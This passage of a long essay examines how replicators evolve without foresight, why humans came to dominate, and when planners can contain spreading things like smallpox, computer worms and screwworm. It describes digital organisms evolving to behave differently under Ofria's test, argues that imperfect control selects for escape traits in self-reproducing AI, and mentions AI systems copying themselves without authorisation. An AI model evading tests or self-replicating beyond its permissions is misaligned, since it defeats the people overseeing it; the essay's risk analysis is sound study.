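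Charles Ofria's case is the most directly relevant to control. He wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random. Programs then evolved to use their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

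The variants whose speed the test missed escaped deletion, without any awareness that they were being tested. The 32 cases can't show how often this happens, though, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

Selection can also solve set problems without a score. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, placed small neural networks in games and let them copy themselves, with mutations, for as long as they stayed alive. In a task that required balancing a pole on a cart, a network that never dropped the pole appeared after about 300 networks had lived. In the table-tennis game Pong, where losing a point meant death, one population evolved a paddle position that kept the rally going forever. Selection favoured the networks that lasted longest, even where a human player would have tried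 to win. In Space Invaders, for example, networks evolved to shoot every alien except the last, because the game and the network's life ended when that alien died.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray started with a working replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language with only ten commands. In every round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair so that either half could overwrite the other, and split the pairs again. Nobody scored the results, yet within 16,000 rounds self-copying programs had taken over in 40 per cent of runs.

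Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. Replicators took over about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, which suggested that the starting noise seldom contained a replicator.

An overlapping group has since revised that conclusion. The earlier experiment could recognise a replicator only once it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests programs one by one. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first replicator:

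| Source of new programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs that rewrite each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra useful byte among the commands | 94,000 |

Random search with well-chosen ingredients was therefore faster than interaction. This is less surprising given that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes. Knierim and colleagues agree that takeover requires interaction, since a program cannot spread without interacting with others.

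Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator arose from noise even after billions of executions, although one they inserted themselves often took over quickly. None arose in a second version of the language either, where a replicator needed only 25 bytes. Selection can improve replicators only after chance or a person has supplied the first one.

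### What selection cannot do

The replicator equation contains only present quantities, with no term for what a variant might lead to later, so a possible later gain cannot offset a loss now in selection.

An engineer can build a prototype that is worse than the current design because she foresees what it will become. Natural selection tends to remove a worse variant even when one more mutation would make it better than the original. In a population of constant size, a variant with half the average fitness loses about half its copies each generation, so a thousand copies fall to about one in ten generations. Biologists call this worse intermediate stage a valley between two peaks of fitness. To cross it, the population needs the right second mutation to appear before the worse variant dies out.

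Evolution can sometimes reach a better solution by passing through worse ones. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's team in Avida, a successor to Tierra that gives programs more processor time for completing logic tasks. The hardest task was to tell whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, and about half the populations evolved a way to do it. Several got there through harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness in half, and later mutations built on them. These populations got past the harmful steps by luck, which is more common in large populations with short generations.

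Selection also cannot prepare a population for a condition it has not met. Without the substance that slowed copying, the resistant RNA and the ordinary RNA both doubled every minute. Resistance therefore gave no advantage until the substance arrived, even if its arrival had been certain. Thompson's chip had the same weakness, since it worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory where it evolved.

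A trait that evolved for one use can happen to help with another. A leading theory holds that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds to fly. But selection can also remove a population's ability to adapt. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero. This helped at first because most mutations do harm, but it left the population unable to improve.

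Selection can spread a trait that drives the whole population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. The replicator equation describes variants' shares of the population, and one variant's share can rise toward 100 per cent while the population shrinks to nothing. Fisher's result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each variant's fitness stays fixed, and a spreading variant may lower the fitness of all variants.

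*Putting theory to the test* reports a clear laboratory case in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, so its neighbours can share the food. Mutants that release none, called cheats, save the energy needed to make the enzymes, but they cannot grow alone on that diet. When the researchers mixed them with normal bacteria, the cheats had the advantage and all four cultures shrank sharply, with three collapsing completely. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves that, in a mathematical model of such a culture, even a tiny number of cheats eventually kills the whole culture. The ratio of enzyme producers to cheats keeps falling until there is too little enzyme to feed either.

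Two of Ray's communities died in a related way. Their programs had grown about tenfold while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

There is much less evidence from the wild. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants as traits that may help individuals while raising their species' risk of extinction.

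A species can also destroy itself without evolving. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes a bacterium that grows best in acidic surroundings but makes them more alkaline, sometimes until the whole population dies. Adaptation occasionally rescues a declining population. When it doesn't, it hardly delays extinction, according to *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population*.

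## Did humans come to dominate through foresight?

Evolution finds solutions without foresight, but people can look ahead, and they dominate most of the world's land. The argument that more intelligent machines would dominate people rests on this one example, which shows that some human ability was enough for dominance but doesn't show which one. Researchers have argued for reasoning about cause and effect, copying other people, and foresight.

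### Reasoning about cause and effect

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) attributes human dominance mostly to reasoning. He notes that nearly all food is part of some other organism, which defends itself with speed, armour or poison. A predator usually gets past a new defence only by evolving a better attack, and then the prey evolves again. Humans can use mental models of how objects, plants and animals behave to work out an attack within a lifetime, or even an afternoon, while their prey can respond only over generations.

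His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had filled a burrow with smoke and sealed its exits, but they kept digging in the wrong places. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it, while the others listened from above for the noise. They then laid the vine along the ground to see where its end had been, dug there and found the armadillo.

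Pinker thinks reasoning worked together with language and cooperation. Language lets a hunter pass on a technique, cooperation gives him a reason to, and each of the three abilities makes the other two more valuable. But he thinks new techniques come from individuals who understand what they are doing.

### Copying and accumulation

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. To live on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the average temperature in the winter months is between −25 and −35 °C, the Inuit sewed waterproof boots with needles finer than the thread, burned seal fat in stone lamps, and strengthened their bows with woven sinew because they had no springy wood.

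Sir John Franklin's British expedition reached King William Island in 1846 with a large library and three years' food, and ice trapped its ships. Everyone died, although the island is rich in animals and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to dress and hunt. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had only six companions.

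A case from Greenland is harder to explain away. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. They remembered and needed these tools but couldn't recreate them for about forty years. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the group adopted them at once and its population grew.

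Boyd and colleagues explain how copying can improve a design that nobody fully understands. If a bow is already fairly good, about half of all very small changes will make it better, even if the maker chooses them at random. A learner who copies the best archer's bow keeps those improvements, along with some features that make no difference. Designs also improve by accident. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a plate, modeled on a ship's rudder, to the stern of his kayak to steady it while he aimed a gun. It worked poorly. Younger hunters made cruder versions and hid them out of embarrassment below the waterline, where the plates worked.

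Individual reasoning can even do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but cyanide in amounts too small to taste can still cause serious illness over time. A cook who skipped a step as an experiment might notice nothing wrong for years.

But copying doesn't automatically make a population better adapted. In the mathematical models that Boyd and colleagues describe, copiers do well at first because they avoid the effort of finding things out. As they become more common, more of them copy other copiers, and their information goes out of date when conditions change. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population ends up no fitter than one that never copied. The population does better only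 if copying also helps people gather or improve information, for instance by letting each generation start from the last one's best design.

### The wheel experiment

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this idea in Lille, in an experiment published in 2019, using a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Participants could move a weight along each spoke to make the wheel reach the end as quickly as possible. Its speed depended on how easily it spun, which improved when the weights were near the hub, and on its balance, which could give it a faster start if it was off-centre.

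The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The students' pay depended on their own wheels and on the next student's. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs tested whether students understood the effect of moving weights toward the hub, and the other five tested whether they understood balance.

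| | First students in the chains | Fifth students |
|---|---|---|
| Average wheel speed (maximum about 154) | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Average score on the ten pairs | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The wheels covered about 70 per cent of the distance to the best possible speed, while measured understanding stayed the same.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they had stopped trying the wheels from which they could have learned about the other.

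Other researchers dispute what the experiment shows. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated it in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Wheels again got faster, but participants' scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to how fast their wheels were. Participants who wrote better theories did build faster wheels, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also describe a version run in Lyon, where the researchers concluded that reasoning about physical objects is important to technical progress.

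Many of the Lille students' wheels had the balance in a favourable position, so the students too had useful intuitions to guide their search, even if they couldn't explain them. Nobody made 25 attempts alone, so the experiment can't show whether a chain of five does better than one person with more practice. It is good evidence that a group can approach the best design with an incomplete theory, but only weak evidence that it could do so with no understanding at all.

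Understanding also matters more when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a copied technique may work only while the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows why the technique worked can adapt it.

### Foresight in people and other animals

The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf thinks that accumulation depends on looking ahead. Many animals use tools and some make them, but he argues in Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals* (2018) that a tool becomes an innovation only when its maker recognises that it will be useful again, and so has a reason to keep, refine and share it. *Homo erectus*, an early human species, seems to have carried stone tools from place to place about 1.8 million years ago. Suddendorf pairs foresight with a drive to exchange thoughts,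 since the easiest way to learn about a possible future is often to ask someone who has been through something similar.

This account needs evidence that other animals lack such foresight. *The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) sets a strict standard for foresight. An animal must act on a problem it doesn't face yet, in a way that neither instinct nor simpler kinds of learning can explain. An animal that stores food before its first winter does not qualify, because it may do so by instinct.

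Crows come close to showing foresight. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), each crow saw a device that needed a particular tool. Five minutes later, with the device out of sight, it chose from five objects, and ten minutes after that it could reach the device. Of the four crows that completed the training, one chose correctly nine times out of ten, two seven times and one three times. Guessing would give two correct choices. The team, which included Suddendorf and researchers who had favoured richer interpretations of animal planning, thinks learned association is an unlikely explanation but cannot rule it out. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) argues that animal researchers underrate such learning, since computer models based on it can beat people at chess.

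Some animals may plan further ahead. *Time in mind* (2026) describes an experiment with eight scrub-jays that had learned they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. On the one evening they had food to store, they hid about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that critics doubt whether such experiments show true foresight, and that some replications have failed. Wild male orangutans also appear to choose a travel direction and call it out a day in advance, according to *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*.

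Apes have more trouble when an event could turn out in two ways. Suddendorf and Jonathan Redshaw dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Four-year-old children covered both exits from the start, while apes and two-year-olds usually covered one and missed half the rewards. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in their studies covered both exits at least once, then went back to covering one.

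Chimpanzees did better on a different test. They could steady two platforms to stop a falling stone from knocking food off, and they steadied both in 72 per cent of trials when the stone might hit either. But they also steadied both in 49 per cent of trials when only one platform was in danger. Redshaw and Suddendorf suspect that a second tube opening merely drew attention to the second platform. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) reply in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* that an earlier experiment of theirs avoided this problem, though they accept that simpler explanations remain possible. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave the forked tube to twelve elephants. Only one regularly covered both openings, in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone.

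Humans clearly plan further ahead than any animal in these experiments, and they handle alternative possibilities better. This doesn't prove that foresight made humans dominant, because grammatical language and cumulative culture also set humans apart, and comparing species cannot separate the effects of the three.

### Large brains came long before great power

The timing of human dominance is hard to explain by intelligence alone. Skeletons much like those of people today go back about 300,000 years, and for most of that time humans were not obviously more powerful than other large animals. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans* lists a 2011 paper by the philosopher Kim Sterelny on the long delay before people began to behave in recognisably modern ways. According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and had occupied almost every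 habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. The industrial revolution happened much too quickly for the evolution of better brains to have caused it.

The same objection applies to foresight, if *Homo erectus* already had a good deal of it. Accumulation explains the delay more easily. If the stock of useful techniques doubled every 10,000 years, it would grow about a millionfold in 200,000 years, but at the halfway point it would be only about 0.1% of its final size.

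Intelligence may still have been what allowed people to begin accumulating techniques, so the slow start doesn't show that it was unnecessary. Bostrom remarks in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that they filled this role because they got there first. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species to cross the threshold would be only just over it. The remark is a conjecture from a single case, but it fits the evidence that individuals struggle to invent what their cultures already contain. It also applies only to starting a civilisation. A later arrival that could copy the techniques people had already collected might need less intelligence than their inventors did, or at least a different kind.

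### The large animals of the Pleistocene

The extinctions of the late Pleistocene offer a test of whether humans needed a plan to dominate. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large animals disappeared in the last stages of this epoch of repeated ice ages, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Pinker reports the view that prehistoric people caused major extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem.

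Researchers disagree about how much climate contributed to the extinctions. In North America, many species died out while people were spreading and temperatures were changing sharply, so the two causes are hard to separate. Some researchers emphasize climate because some northern species lost much of their habitat as the ice age ended. Others emphasize hunting because many of the same animals had survived earlier warm periods, Australia lost its large animals at a different time from the Americas, and Africa, where animals had lived beside humans longest, lost fewer. Island extinctions are stronger evidence that people were responsible. New Zealand's moa, a group of large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of human settlement, with no comparable change in climate. People were probably a major cause in many places, and climate's contribution probably varied by region and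 species.

Hunting could have had this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a population of a million large animals can grow by 2 per cent a year, and hunters kill 2.5 per cent. The population shrinks by half a per cent a year and takes about 2,800 years to disappear. This assumes that the hunters have other food, and so keep killing the same share as the animals become rare. During one person's thirty years of hunting, the population would fall by 14 per cent, which would be hard to notice without records. Each hunt might require careful planning, but perhaps only a few days ahead.

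Modern people have also caused long-term damage that they did not foresee. In the interview *The human mind is a virtual time machine* (Bhattacharya, 2023), Suddendorf cites the inventor Thomas Midgley, who added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly and introduced CFCs as refrigerants. Midgley did not foresee that the lead would cause pollution or that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

The Pleistocene hunters may also have changed their own species. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes a hypothesis that prey became smaller over the Pleistocene, which favoured people with better tools, more cooperation and greater intelligence. If so, human intelligence helped cause the loss of large animals and also increased because of it.

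### Could a system with little foresight do the same?

A system might be able to copy techniques and build on them but rarely look far ahead. On Pinker's account, its prospects would depend on how well it reasons about causes. If it reasoned poorly, it would find new methods slowly, and people could counter each one as quickly as they once outwitted their prey. But a system that reasoned well might do well even with a short planning horizon, since the hunter with the vine only had to think as far ahead as the burrow.

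If Boyd and colleagues are right, a lack of foresight is less of a handicap for a system. It would still need a source of new variants, a reliable way to tell which ones work, and enough members to keep what they learn. Copying alone would achieve little, as their models show. Software can preserve a technique exactly, so it need not lose skills as the Greenland group did, but exact copies introduce no improvements.

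Suddendorf's position is the least favourable to a system without foresight. Such a system would have no reason to keep something that was not yet useful, and it could not prepare for what its opponents might do next. People could make up for this if they foresaw a use for its techniques and saved, improved and distributed them. Butler's machines depended on their human keepers in much the same way.

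Accumulated knowledge best explains why human power kept growing even though human brains did not. Reasoning and some foresight probably explain why people accumulated so much more knowledge than chimpanzees. None of the three accounts requires early humans to have planned their dominance. Early humans could have become dominant by solving immediate problems and keeping the solutions, though they were all far more intelligent than a worm or a virus.

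## When can a planning opponent contain something that only spreads?

People can find out how a virus, a weed or a computer worm spreads and prepare for its next outbreak, whereas the large animals of the Pleistocene could not plan a defence against human hunters. Whether people contain an outbreak depends mainly on how much of the spread they block and how many times it doubles before they act.

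### How much spread people have to block

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one existing case produces. If people block a share b of transmissions, each case produces only R(1 − b) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when that figure is below one, which means that

b > 1 − 1/R

With R at 5, people have to block more than 80 per cent of transmissions to make an outbreak shrink. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10,000 cases. If people block 90 per cent of transmissions, each case leads to an average of 0.5 new cases, and the tenth round of infection produces about ten cases. If they block 70 per cent, each case leads to an average of 1.5 new cases, and the tenth round produces about 577,000.

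This threshold favours the side that plans, because people don't have to find every case. Once they block enough, the outbreak dies out without further effort. But they have to pass the threshold everywhere. If a country blocks 85 per cent on average but only 60 per cent in one city, the outbreak will continue there and spread to the rest of the country.

### How much a late response costs

Until people respond, an unchecked replicator multiplies by

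2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

An invasive plant that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as numerous after ten years. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the Slammer computer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it needed only 85 seconds to grow by the same factor. Their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), compares it with Code Red, a worm from 2001.

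| Replicator | Doubling time | Delay before response | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive plant (assumed figures) | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 1 hour | About 3-fold |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 1 hour | Runs out of vulnerable machines within minutes |

A response that takes a year may be quick enough for a slow-growing tree but useless against influenza. Foresight helps most by shortening the delay. Before the first case appears, people can set up monitoring, agree on what to do and stockpile the remedy.

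### Why some eradication campaigns succeeded

Smallpox had a reproduction number of roughly 5, so the threshold for stopping its spread was preventing about 80 per cent of transmissions. Vaccinating 80 per cent of everyone was one way to reach it, but another way needed less vaccine. In eastern Nigeria, where vaccine was short, health workers looked for people with the rash and vaccinated those around them. Smallpox stopped spreading there although fewer than half the population had received the vaccine, because the workers had concentrated on the people most likely to pass on the virus. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

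Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed cattle, is the only other infectious disease that people have eradicated. A vaccination campaign in the 1960s and 1970s cleared it from most of Africa but left a few pockets of infection, and when governments relaxed their efforts, the disease spread across the continent again. A later campaign tracked down and eliminated the remaining pockets, helped by a vaccine that could survive without refrigeration. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001.

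The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. People control it by breeding huge numbers of males in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. Wild females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring.

Suppose each generation of flies would be five times as large as the last without intervention. To shrink the population, more than 80 per cent of matings must be sterile, which takes more than four sterile males for every wild one. If a factory releases nine million sterile males per generation against one million wild males, the number of wild males falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and finally zero. The method works better as the fly becomes rarer, because the same release outnumbers the wild males by more. With a release of only three million, the wild population would grow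 by a quarter in the first generation and be harder to stop in the next.

The United States, Mexico and Central America used this method to clear the fly over several decades and kept it out with a barrier of sterile flies in Panama. In recent years it has moved north again. The first US case of the present outbreak came on 3 June 2026, and there were 15 by 22 June (Kite, *New World screwworm in Texas*, 2026). By 12 November there were 128 in three states (Kite, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, 2026), so confirmed cases had doubled about every 46 days since 22 June.

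People knew how to stop the New World screwworm fly but could no longer do it on the necessary scale. In June, politicians of both parties agreed that the United States was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum, 2026, *As New World screwworm reaches Texas*). The shortage was still hampering the response in late November (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

Four features separate the easier targets from the harder ones:

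| Target | Hidden reservoir | Visible cases | Escapes the remedy by changing | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rinderpest | No lasting one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screwworm | Wild animals | Mostly, in livestock | Not so far | No. Releases have to continue |
| Argentine ant | Nests in soil and walls | Often only once it is common | Little sign of it | No. Insecticide wears off |
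| SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 | Some animals | Often not | Yes | No. Protection fades |

Each feature affects the share of transmissions that people can block. They cannot block spread from a reservoir they don't know about or from a person who seems well. If the target changes, a remedy that blocked 85 per cent last year may block 60 per cent this year. As immunity to SARS-CoV-2 built up, selection increasingly favoured variants that escape antibodies, according to *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century*. If the remedy doesn't last, people have to reach the threshold again every season.

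A campaign can succeed without all four features. The one against the screwworm did, because sterile males find wild females that no inspector could. People have also made more than 1,500 attempts to remove established invasive species from islands, and 88 per cent succeeded, according to the biodiversity panel IPBES. An island is small enough to search, and the sea keeps the species from returning. People rarely have either advantage on continents.

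### Computer worms

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Within a day it had reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. Morris meant it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the extra copies slowed those machines severely. Experts at several universities analyzed the program and circulated fixes within a day or so.

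The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for such a response. It was only 376 bytes long, and it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines and think the true number was higher. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic cut off whole networks, and airlines cancelled flights. Network operators began filtering it out within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

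The published figures show that people could not have contained the worm manually once it was spreading. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 internet addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy would find a new vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. If each infected machine ran for an hour before someone disconnected it, R would be about 250, and people would have had to block 99.6 per cent of transmissions. They could have done that only in advance. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but the owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it.

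In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm, a public collection of ready-made code packages that programmers build into their own software. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 430 infected packages one day after the attack began. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count the same day. The two billion installs measure how widely the packages were used, not how many machines the worm infected.

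None of these worms gained lasting control of the machines it reached. People owned the machines and could disconnect, repair or erase them. ChainDrop depended on credentials that their owners could cancel. A fix that worked on one copy of a worm generally worked on the rest. The Morris worm and Slammer were too disruptive to overlook.

Some of this was luck. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, defenders would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Suppressing a worm is also easier than eradicating it. ChainDrop belonged to the Shai-Hulud family of worms, and *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that code from an earlier member appeared in four new package releases in September, after 111 days without a sighting. People had written and released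 all of these worms, so the defenders were not the only ones planning.

### How incomplete control selects for resistance

Bacteria vary, unlike the copies of a simple worm. In a hypothetical population of a billion, one in ten million, or 100 cells, can survive a drug. The drug kills 99.99 per cent of the others. The survivors then grow back to a billion, and a doctor gives the drug again.

| Stage | Resistant cells | Ordinary cells | Resistant share |
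|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | About 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the first treatment | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After regrowth | 1 million | 999 million | 0.1% |
| After the second treatment | 1 million | 100,000 | 91% |
| After regrowth | 909 million | 91 million | 91% |
| After a third treatment | 909 million | 9,100 | More than 99.99% |

The first treatment kills all but about one cell in 10,000, but the third kills only 9 per cent. No cell has learned anything, and the example doesn't need new mutations. It assumes that resistant cells grow as fast as the others, but resistance often slows growth, which gives doctors more time.

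Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply the same reasoning to AI systems that evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control these systems' reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help them escape it. This is too strong as a general rule. The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns were imperfect for years, but neither virus is known to have evolved a way around its vaccine. The vaccines trained the immune system to recognise many parts of the virus, so one or two mutations were not enough to escape recognition. Selection can spread a useful mutation only after it has occurred, and each success left fewer viruses in which one could occur.

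People with foresight can make such variants much rarer. If one cell in ten million resists the first drug, and one in ten million resists a second drug that works differently, only about one in 100 trillion will resist both, so a billion cells will almost certainly contain none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. They can also give the next dose before the population grows back. In the example, a second treatment given immediately would leave about 110 cells, which the immune system might be able to kill.

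A control measure that relies on visible cases can also make future cases harder to see. In parts of Vietnam, farmers facing African swine fever have removed the pigs that looked ill, often without laboratory tests, instead of culling the whole herd. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* warns that this favours strains that cause mild or delayed symptoms, because pigs that carry them stay in the herd and keep infecting others. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs had escaped in much the same way, by evolving to copy slowly during his tests.

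### Do such contests end in an arms race?

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be very hard to stamp out, but he doesn't think they would win. He expects a lasting arms race in which attackers and defenders keep adapting. His closest comparison is the computer virus. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer, and decades of computer viruses have produced no true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

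The containment threshold helps to explain why hosts usually survive. A parasite that kills its hosts leaves fewer to infect. If R is 5 when hosts are plentiful and falls in proportion to their numbers, it reaches one when a fifth of them are left, and the epidemic then declines. Hosts and parasites may also evolve. When Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains were more common, because their victims lived longer and infected more rabbits. The rabbits also became more resistant.

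The reasoning fails when a parasite doesn't depend on the host it is killing. The chytrid fungus, for example, can persist in species that tolerate it while it wipes out others. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, lost both of its native rat species within about a decade after ship rats arrived, and DNA from museum specimens suggests that a parasite the ship rats carried was responsible. Surviving hosts also give a biased picture, because we can't study the hosts that parasites exterminated long ago.

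Mirror bacteria might be a worse exception. Nobody has made these bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports analyses suggesting that they could evade both immune systems and the predators that keep natural bacteria in check, and that attempts to contain them would probably fail. An arms race requires each side to be able to respond to the other, and here the defenders might not be able to respond in time.

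Boudry himself names the large animals that people hunted to extinction as an exception. He thinks this case was different because a uniquely intelligent species faced large and dumb prey, whereas escaped AI systems would have to compete with obedient ones working for people. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on whether the obedient systems would be numerous, capable and quick enough.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst one that experts consider possible. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. The reply does not directly address the arms-race argument, but the abstract of their original paper, *Evolvable AI*, describes a coevolutionary arms race as harmful in itself and something to avoid.

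In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that the precautionary principle doesn't account for the harm of giving up a useful technology, as when countries rejected nuclear power and burned fossil fuels instead. He repeats that arms races rarely end in permanent victory and adds that viruses often become less lethal over time. But rabies still kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, so we can't rely much on that tendency. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the two sides disagree more about urgency than about what to do.

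Boudry's precedents are good evidence that extermination is not the usual outcome. They are weaker evidence that people would stay in control, because a host can survive a parasite that it never gets rid of. A lasting arms race also requires defenders to adapt about as fast as their opponent. Antivirus companies have mostly kept up with the human programmers who write viruses, but bacteria have sometimes outpaced the makers of antibiotics.

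### Physical limits on runaway replicators

Even without an opponent, a replicator eventually runs short of some resource. Slammer's growth began to slow after about three minutes because its copies were competing for the same network capacity. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out the equivalent limits for grey goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Grey goo refers to Drexler's imagined machines that turn living things into copies of themselves.

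If each machine could copy itself in about 100 seconds and nothing got in the way, a single machine and its copies could convert all life on Earth in little more than two hours. But machines released at one site and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the planet. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut the minimum to 40 minutes, but somebody would have to plan that, so travel time would limit an accidental release the most.

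Heat is a more serious obstacle. Breaking down living matter and building machines from it would release energy, and if that happened too quickly, the planet would become so hot that the remaining food burned or boiled. The shortest possible time for the final doubling is roughly

t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat released during that doubling, T is the Earth's surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the heat from sunlight. The term kT⁴ is the rate at which the Earth radiates heat into space, with k a constant. Freitas assumes 100 million joules of waste heat per kilogram of machine, which makes E about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the machines warm the planet by only about 4 °C, to 285 kelvins, the answer is about 20 months. Faster machines would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

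The heat limit would barely slow the machines at first. In an example where the planet warms to 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, the limit takes effect only when the machines amount to 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. Growing exponentially, they would reach that point in under two hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. Very slow machines would also have to outpace the regrowth of plants and other life. Freitas estimates that this would require consuming between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

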